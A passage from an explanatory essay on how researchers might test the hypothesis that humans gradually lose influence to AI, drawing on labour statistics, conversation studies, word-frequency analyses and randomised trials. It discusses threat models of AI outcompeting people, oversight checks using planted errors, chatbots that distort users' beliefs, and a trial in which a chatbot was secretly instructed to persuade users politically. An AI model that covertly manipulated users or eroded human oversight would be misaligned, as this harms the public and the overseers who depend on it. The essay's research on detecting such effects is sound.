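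## What could be measured as a loss of human influence to AI

Critics and defenders of fingerprinting disagree about how to analyse temperature records, but both accept that thermometers measure temperature. Researchers who want to test gradual disempowerment have no comparable instrument for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they worry about lack an external reference point for judging how well those systems serve people.

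### What the hypothesis predicts

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In the more extreme one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

In the economy, labour's share of national income would fall toward zero, and AI systems would make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. People might still live well on dividends or state payments. In culture, AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and choose much of what reaches them. Human artists might do more elaborate work than ever and still have little effect on the wider culture. Governments would still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI to write laws and even to tell them what the law is.

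Ordinary statistics are a poor test of whether people are losing influence to AI. Fast economic growth, less crime and better public services would be equally consistent with relative disempowerment and with a future in which AI works well for everyone. A graph in the paper, inspired by economic simulations, shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before AI has taken over every task, so rising wages in the early years would also be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

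Kulveit and colleagues name several quantities and say which way each should move. Unlike Hansen in his climate projections, they give no dates or amounts.

### The proposed measures

The table lists most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The judgements in the other columns are not from their paper.

| Measure | Can researchers repeat it in the same way? | Values from before AI | What it records |
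|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Yes, from national accounts | Over a century in the US | Income from work, which is one source of influence |
| AI's share of national output | Not until statisticians agree how to separate it from labour and capital | Near zero | Use |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Only with fixed definitions and access to firms | Near zero | Use |
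| Unsupervised spending by AI | Perhaps, from payment records | Near zero | Use, and some transfer of control |
| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Only if people can still recognise it | Near zero | Use |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Yes, with repeated surveys | Near zero | Use |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, from the text of laws | As far back as the texts go | How hard the law is to understand |
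| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Partly, by comparing opinion polls with laws | Several decades in some countries | Influence |

The measured share of corporate decisions made by AI depends on how a survey defines an AI decision. Suppose an AI system ranks three suppliers and a manager approves the first. If one survey counts this as a human decision and the next counts it as an AI decision, the share will rise although nothing in the firm has changed.

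Several of the measures start near zero because they count AI itself. Researchers hardly need statistics to detect an increase, but the increase shows only that people are using AI. In the household example, such a measure is like a meter on the new freezer, which shows how much electricity the freezer uses but not whether the household's total use has changed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation, which has a long historical record, as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. But laws also grow longer when legislatures regulate new industries. And if AI assistants can explain the law to anyone, it might become easier to use even as it grows more complex, while people become more dependent on the assistants.

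The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the measure closest to the hypothesis. Researchers could assess it by comparing what voters say they want with what legislatures pass. Even this comparison could be misleading, because AI may also change what voters want. If a government used AI to persuade people to support its plans, laws would match public opinion more closely even though the public had less influence.

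### When using AI means losing influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, makes the main objection to measures of AI use, which is that many proposals do not distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers would not necessarily have lost any power that matters, and many people would be pleased to get more work done.

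Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, two insurers could have the same adoption figure, with AI settling 90 percent of claims at each, but keep different amounts of control. At one, staff check a sample, overturn some of the results, and could take the work back within a week. At the other, staff approve everything and nobody remembers how to assess a claim.

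The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews. For *Working with AI* (2026), for example, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, conducted 66 interviews about how AI is changing work at 58 companies that use it. People described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Adoption figures would not have shown this. But interviews are slow to repeat, these companies were all Anthropic's customers, and a reorganised job may give the worker either more or less control.

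Another suggestion is to use a formal definition of power, such as how well someone could achieve a wide range of possible goals from their current position. The post points out that a person with a remote control for the universe is not very powerful without knowing what the buttons do. If the remote has four buttons with different results and the person wants one of those results, someone who knows the buttons succeeds every time, while someone who has to guess succeeds one time in four. Counting the available results would give both people the same score, so a good measure has to include understanding. Such a measure would also be hard to apply to a whole economy, because nobody can list all the options and goals in one.

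Researchers could test understanding more directly by asking people to predict what an AI system will do. For example, officials could predict which benefit claims a system will refuse, and researchers could score their predictions every year. These scores would not measure control, since an official may correctly predict a refusal but be unable to change it.

People can misjudge how AI affects them, so asking them whether they feel disempowered is an easy but fallible measure. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. Software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they were 19 percent slower. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20 percent faster.

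Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users of Claude to records of how they used it. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and autonomy. Delegation may benefit them, or optimistic people may delegate more. Anthropic also notes that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

### Planting errors

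The post's most practical suggestion is to send human overseers some decisions they should reject and count how many they approve. This would expose rubber-stamping, which becomes more tempting as AI produces more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

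Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong decisions among the real ones each year, and its overseers catch 40 in the first year and 30 in the second. The catch rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.2. The agency would have to plant about 1,100 wrong decisions a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller drop, from 80 to 75 percent.

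Unlike an adoption figure, the catch rate can show that people are still supervising AI well as they use more of it. Researchers could also plant the same errors in work done by people, for comparison. But the planted errors would need to stay as hard to catch as AI's real mistakes. If the real mistakes become subtler while the planted ones stay the same, the catch rate will hold steady as real oversight gets worse.

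A comment below the post points out a bigger gap, which is that overseers may notice a problem but do nothing because they fear legal liability, or their organisation may respond too slowly. Researchers should therefore also record what happens after an overseer catches an error. If overseers catch 80 percent of errors and the organisation corrects half of those, it corrects only 40 percent of all errors. Even a perfect score would only show influence over individual decisions, since the overseers may have no say in whether the agency uses AI or what rules it follows.

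### Records of the cause

Measures of AI use are still valuable because a detection and attribution study needs a history of the suspected cause. Here, that history would be an exposure series, a record of how much AI each place, sector or group used over time.

METR's time horizon is the best-known curve of AI progress. METR times expert developers on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long the experts need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to The Star, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, but by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

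The series has had its own calibration problem. Better models need harder tests, so in January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. To keep the record comparable, researchers have to run older models on the new tasks, just as Keeling's group kept its old reference gases. The critic Nathan Witkin considers the method so flawed that the results are nearly useless.

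Even a perfect time horizon would measure what AI can do on programming and AI research tasks, not how much people use it. It also gives one number for each model, with no breakdown by country or industry.

The Anthropic Economic Index is closer to an exposure series. Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with Claude and publishes the results by occupation and place. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77 percent of business uses through its programming interface were automation, compared with about 50 percent on its website, Claude.ai.

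In March 2026 Anthropic reported slightly more augmentation in both Claude.ai and its programming interface. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the augmentation share on Claude.ai rose from 52 percent in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026. PPC Land adds that automation through the programming interface fell sharply because Anthropic changed how it classified the work. Someone who compared the published figures over time could have mistaken this change for a real drop in automation.

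The June 2026 edition changed the method again, replacing week-long samples with continuous ones. It also rated how much Claude decides for itself from 1 to 5, using an autonomy measure Anthropic had introduced in January. Sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat and office tools. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task. For blog posts, for example, the median conversation in the chat and office tools had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

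Hours of work might be a simpler measure of exposure. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, but if many firms published this ratio, researchers could compare industries.

None of these records shows whether people have lost influence. A capable model may go unused in a laboratory, and a firm may automate most of its correspondence while its managers still make every important decision. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them, but there is no agreed scale for either capabilities or control, so a steeper METR curve cannot show that the gap is widening.

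### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment itself. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

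The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. The definition of disempowerment deliberately excludes some effects of using AI. People who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS have lost a skill but are not disempowered in this sense.

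A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common severe type was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which was found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

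The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

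Classification errors could matter more than the small sampling error. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the rate for severe reality distortion. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be more than one level off only for the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

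The trend analysis used a different sample, more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from around June 2025. Users had shifted toward riskier subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects.

The researchers could not tell what caused the rise. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the share grew over several months instead of jumping. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. The share can also rise because users complain less about other things. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 show signs of disempowerment and another 400 are rated to complain about simple mistakes. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations,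 and the same 20 make up 2.9 percent of them instead of 2 percent.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential. The same was true where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which is another reason to distrust self-reports.

The study addresses the objection about adoption better than any usage figure does, but it examines individual conversations, not institutions. Its definition counts people as empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their values, even if they have no influence on the world. Everyone could therefore count as empowered in a society where AI runs the economy and the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a link between disempowerment in conversations and in institutions. Important work might drift away from human values if teams of people and AI outcompete people working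 alone and their work expresses those values less faithfully.

### The missing social mechanisms

Jedlička argues that human influence probably would not decline steadily, because societies respond to new technology in ways that gradual scenarios leave out. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a bank. They also organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds, and early decisions may be hard to reverse. All the measures above would be harder to interpret if the decline were not steady.

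The critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep each other in check. They argue that such checks can backfire. For example, if a government distributes the profits from AI, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. But Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist and when resistance might succeed, which is Jedlička's main complaint.

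Nobody seems to have published a reply as of early December 2026. An earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), proposes a political mechanism in which governments deal with visible emergencies while the slow loss of human participation in the economy gets no attention. This describes only a process that makes matters worse, so it does not address the criticism.

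Jedlička's argument also affects what a test could show, because voters and firms may react to a published index of disempowerment, whereas a volcano does not react to a published temperature record. If public alarm leads to new rules and the index improves, researchers will have to work out whether the hypothesis was wrong or the rules caused the improvement.

### The closest candidate to a Keeling curve

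Labour's share of national income is the existing record closest to a Keeling curve. Statisticians calculate it regularly, its long and stable history provides a baseline, and Kulveit and colleagues predict which way it should move.

The labour share is not closely connected to influence, however. A fall could mean that power has passed to human shareholders or to AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect people for long, citing an argument that English landowners lost power to industrialists despite their early advantage. The labour share would not show whether human shareholders were losing power to AI in a similar way. Other causes also affect the labour share, so researchers would need to attribute a fall as carefully as climate scientists attribute a rise in temperature.

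The catch rate for planted errors measures something much closer to human control, but it covers only decisions that people still review, and researchers would have to start the record now, in workplaces that already use AI. Keeling also started late, after more than a century of industrial emissions. But the air he sampled at Mauna Loa represented much of the hemisphere, while the catch rate in one office is weak evidence of the rate in another.

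## Finding out what would have happened without AI

To find out how AI has changed human influence, researchers need a good measure of that influence and an estimate of what it would have been without AI. If an agency's overseers catch fewer planted errors this year than last, AI may have made them careless, or experienced staff may have retired. Climate scientists make this kind of estimate by running a model without human emissions. Nobody has a comparably tested model of society, so people who study AI's effects have mostly used other methods.

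By the end of 2024, few researchers had tried to find out what would have happened without AI. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 publications on how generative AI might harm the information environment. The fear that it would undermine democratic decisions appeared in just over a third of them. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies that tested, for example, whether people could tell AI content from human content.

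Lai and colleagues also held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers, who arrived at four questions that any serious study would have to answer:

1. How can researchers reliably detect that AI was used?
2. What is the baseline against which they will measure change?
3. Is the system fairly controlled, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a democracy?
4. What else influences the system, and how can researchers account for it?

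Researchers have much better baselines for some harms than for others. Police and banks recorded losses from online fraud before generative AI arrived, so researchers can measure whether losses have grown. Most work on disinformation campaigns consists of separate case studies, so nobody knows how common the campaigns were before generative AI. Some claims need two baselines. To test whether fabricated papers are eroding trust in science, researchers would need the earlier rate of unreliable papers and the earlier level of trust. Databases of retracted papers give part of that rate, but only editors and reviewers know how many bad papers they rejected.

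Even a good baseline doesn't show what would have happened without AI, because most things would have changed anyway. If fraud losses were already growing by 10 percent a year and then grew by 15 percent, AI can account for at most the extra 5 points, unless growth would otherwise have slowed.

### Extending an earlier trend

The simplest way to allow for change already under way is to extend the earlier trend and measure how far the data depart from it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) does this for word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, overuse certain words. If those words suddenly become more common than their earlier trend predicts, researchers are probably using LLMs to write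 or edit.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Kobak and colleagues took the trend from 2021 and 2022 and ignored 2023, which LLMs might already have affected. The preprint of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the formula for each word:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

A word's share is the proportion of abstracts that contain it. If a word was becoming rarer, the bracket is set to zero, which makes the estimate of excess use more cautious.

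Suppose 20 percent of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 20.5 percent in 2022. If that trend had continued, 21.5 percent would have contained it in 2024. If the actual share was 26 percent, the excess is 4.5 percentage points, and LLMs must have been used on at least 4.5 percent of abstracts. Using them on fewer could not produce the excess, even if they added the word every time.

The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected in 2024, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Kobak and colleagues then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The share was 13.4 points higher than expected for a group of ten common words and 13.6 points higher for a group of 291 rarer words, so they concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5 percent of the year's abstracts.

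They also repeated the calculation for earlier years as a control run, to show how far word use strays from its trend without LLMs. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced large excesses, but in subject words such as "covid" and "lockdown". Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. The type of word can therefore serve as a fingerprint that distinguishes the effect of LLMs from that of a new research topic.

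The 13.5 percent was a loose lower bound, because some LLM-edited abstracts would have contained the words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened it by dividing the excess by the share of texts that would not otherwise have contained the word:

LLM-assisted share ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

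In December 2025, for example, 50 percent of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33 percent. The extra 17 points had to come from the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. Since 17 is about 25 percent of 67, the lower bound on the share of LLM-edited abstracts rises from 17 to 25 percent. With a large enough group of words, almost every LLM-edited text contains at least one, so the bound comes close to the true share. In simulated data, the method's estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true share.

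Holzwarth and colleagues applied it to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. By December 2025, 89 percent of full papers and 68 percent of abstracts showed signs of LLM use. For 2024 as a whole, they estimated 31 percent for abstracts, more than double the earlier bound, although the two studies used different collections of papers.

These estimates depend on what human authors would have written without LLMs, which gets harder to know every year. People who read a lot of LLM text may pick up its vocabulary, while others avoid words that would make them look like chatbot users. Suppose 98.9 percent of papers contain a marker word, and the old trend predicts 90 percent. The formula gives an LLM-assisted share of 89 percent. If changes in human habits had raised the true figure without LLMs to 95 percent, the LLM-assisted share would be 78 percent, and at 98 percent it would be 45 percent.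 Holzwarth and colleagues think such drift is smaller and slower than the direct effect of LLM editing. Surveys offer some support, including one from mid-2025 in which more than 70 percent of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing.

The result is a good exposure series for biomedical writing, but it does not measure lost influence. In 2025 the estimated share was 72 percent in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37 percent where most are. Many authors are probably using LLMs to fix their English, which may give them more say in their field.

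Extrapolation worked well here because LLMs arrived suddenly and changed word use within two years. Gradual disempowerment would have no such clear starting date. If researchers misjudge an indicator's earlier trend by 0.2 percentage points a year, their counterfactual will be off by 0.4 points after two years and by 4 points after twenty.

### Comparing groups with more and less exposure

If researchers can find a group that AI has affected less, they can use what happened to that group as the counterfactual instead of extending a trend. The best-known example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of young American workers. The three Stanford researchers used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks LLMs could plausibly do, then split them into five groups.

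Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent. It was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been (89/110 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

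Two details make AI a more plausible cause. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, which counts against causes that would have hurt everyone in those occupations. Young people's employment losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, with no similar fall where people mainly use it to help them work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, while dismissals and resignations did not rise.

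Interest rates are an obvious rival explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Remote work, which makes juniors harder to train, or disrupted education during the pandemic may also have hurt young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls to a regression. The table shows employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

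| Controls | Gap (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to 1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to 3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Remote work also explains little in these data, though the economists Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that it explains much more.

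Education is harder to rule out. Controlling for it halves the gap, and the interval then includes zero. Climate scientists face the same difficulty when two causes leave similar patterns. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few cases that would separate the effect of education from that of exposure. Controlling for education may also remove part of AI's own effect, if LLMs are best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as a range.

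Another problem is that the decline started before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell back. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it had returned to its 2018–2019 relative level. A correction after a boom should have stopped around there, but the relative decline continued for about another 17 points. The boom therefore cannot explain the later decline, although some other long-running change might.

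The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −13.2 points in the payroll sample, but only −2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, with an interval from −5.5 to 1.1. The estimates from the two sources were close for professional, information and financial services. Changes in how the bureau weighted its survey may explain part of the difference in other industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not estimated a causal effect.

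If AI were the main cause, similar gaps should appear in other countries that use it. France fits this prediction best. In October 2026 its central bank published a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, *Generative AI*, which found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The French data also have the remote-work problem. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes that the office jobs easiest to do from home are also easier to automate.

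Evidence from elsewhere is weaker or suggests the opposite. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In Sweden, young people are finding it harder to get jobs in fields exposed to AI, but Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall drop in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy.

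Norway is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that AI explains the American gap. In 2025, 35 percent of its workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Yet researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Norwegian firms may use AI differently from American ones or find it harder to change their hiring, but both explanations are guesses.

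Comparing occupations by exposure can also overstate AI's effect on total employment, because people who aren't hired in one group may find work in the other. Controls cannot fix this. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads firms in one group to hire 10 fewer. If all 10 find jobs in the other group, the totals become 90 and 110. The exposed group is now 18 percent below the other, although just as many young people have work. Something like this may have happened in the payroll sample, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but that measure would miss new graduates who went straight into less exposed jobs.

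Researchers could also make the opposite error and miss a real effect. If AI weakened every worker's bargaining position by the same amount, the gap between the two groups would be zero. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to affect a whole society, so the comparison groups may be losing influence too.

### Assigning AI at random

A randomised trial deals with rival explanations better than any list of controls, because the groups differ only by chance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran one to test whether a company could secretly use its chatbot to change people's political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

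The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks to get familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

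Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale (95 percent interval from almost zero to 0.069). Measured as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point (interval from −1.6 to 3.7). The single conversation in which the persuasion was open shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the vote.

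Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect across the whole group, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

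Timing probably also explains some of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before they were measured. In another test in the same project, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect had fallen to 0.10. The effect of the open conversation about basic income might have faded too, but nobody measured it again later.

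People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their reaction is a small example of the social resistance that Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out.

The trial is good evidence that secret instructions of this kind have modest effects over two months, but it cannot exclude effects that are small but politically important. If a company moved 1 percent of all voters from one side to the other, the margin would change by 2 points, enough to decide a close election. With 2,566 people, the trial's standard error on the vote was 1.36 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true shift of 1 point would require a standard error of about 0.36 points, and therefore roughly 37,000 people. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a point would take 3.7 million. The seven surveys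 during the trial gave no clear sign that the effect was growing, but a process that takes decades could easily look flat over eight weeks.

Effects on institutions are even harder to measure, because the people in both groups live in the same society. Suppose politicians and newspapers start using chatbots to decide what to say, which shifts everyone's opinions by 5 points, and using a chatbot yourself adds another point. A trial that gives chatbots to half its participants will measure the 1 point and miss the other 5. Competition causes the same problem. A trial at one firm can show what happens when its managers hand decisions to AI, but not what happens to managers who refuse when all their rivals have accepted, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

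Researchers could randomise whole offices or towns to measure some of these wider effects. But a country has only one legislature and one economy, so a national trial would have no control group.

### Simulating an economy

Researchers have only one economy to study, but they can build a model of it, as climate scientists do with the climate. Several papers have tried to simulate what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most human work, entered the labour market.

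*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to people, counting AGI's work as labour. Human wages start at 1 and fall exponentially as AGI takes over a larger share of the work:

human wage = e^(−λ × AGI's share of labour)

The constant λ sets how quickly wages fall. When AGI does half the work, the human wage is 0.78 if λ is 0.5 and 0.37 if λ is 2. Human economic power collapses as AGI's share of the work approaches one.

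Wages are at least measurable, and this model predicts that they fall from the start for any positive λ, whereas the gradual disempowerment paper predicts that they rise at first and collapse later. Early pay data could in principle distinguish between the two predictions. So far, the Stanford payroll study has found little difference in base pay between workers more and less exposed to AI, which doesn't support an early fall. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and today's AI does far less of the work than the model's AGI.

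The model's main quantity, the human share of labour income, is harder to measure. When a firm pays for an AI system, statisticians record the money as revenue of the company that sells it, not as wages, so nobody publishes the share as the model defines it.

*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) compares several equations for how human and AGI labour combine to produce goods, and the resulting balance of power depends heavily on which equation is used. With a linear equation, AGI inevitably comes to dominate. With another, power shifts back and forth in cycles. In a third, named after the nineteenth-century economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen, diminishing returns eventually limit AGI's influence and people are never fully displaced.

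One of the equations makes the result depend on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can swap one kind of labour for the other. With an elasticity of 2, for example, firms use about 2 percent more AI relative to people when AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to people. Economists have a standard formula for what this implies if people and AI are each paid what they add to output:

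growth in (AI income / human income) = [growth in (AI labour / human labour)]^((elasticity − 1) / elasticity)

Both growth figures are multiples, so 100 means a hundredfold increase. Suppose people start with 90 percent of the income, and AI labour then grows a hundredfold while human labour stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Human share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% |
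| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 5 | 18% |

If the elasticity of substitution between human work and AI is below 1, AI can't easily replace human work, so abundant AI makes that work more valuable and the human share rises; if it is above 1, the share falls. Researchers can simulate what each elasticity implies, but they have to estimate the real value from data, and it may change as AI learns to do more.

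No one seems to have checked a model of disempowerment the way Hausfather and colleagues checked old climate projections. There are no observations yet to compare with models of AGI, but researchers could still test the same equations on earlier technologies or on the spread of today's AI. Similar tests give scientists some confidence in climate models, which reproduce the seasons and the cooling after volcanic eruptions.

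Some formal descriptions are not meant to be measured. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but describe this as conceptual shorthand. The value would depend on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Simulations can also repeat a questionable assumption from the scenarios they are based on. Jedlička observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and a model that steadily increases AGI labour makes the same assumption.

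### From jobs and opinions to influence

The empirical studies measured writing habits, employment and opinions, and each finding would have to be linked to human influence before it counted as evidence about it. Fewer jobs for young people might matter because today's juniors become the experts who check AI's work in twenty years. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same generation for much of its career and find out whether it could still spot AI's mistakes. If the missing juniors found work elsewhere with just as much responsibility, the 19 percent gap would be weak evidence about who is in control.

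A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily show a loss of influence, since people change their minds after good arguments as well as manipulative ones, and a voter who has done so still has a vote. Covert persuasion reduces people's influence if it lets a company choose what the public wants, but a 1-point shift on one policy is far too small to show that. The hypothesis also concerns permanent losses. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of recovering it, and none of these studies tested whether people could recover it.

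The Carnegie paper comes closest to measuring influence in its hospital example. A hospital can record when doctors consult AI, how often they follow its advice, and how their patients fare. With records from before AI arrived, researchers could estimate how many decisions the advice had changed and whether the doctors were right to accept it. Lai and colleagues expect studies of such controlled systems to be the most credible. They are much less hopeful about studies of democracy, where the think tank Freedom House uses 25 factors just to describe how free a country is.

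## Designing a test of gradual disempowerment

A test of gradual disempowerment could start in organisations that make and record many similar decisions about individuals, such as hospitals, insurers and benefit offices, because AI's effects are easiest to study there. The test in this section is an illustration that nobody has run, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

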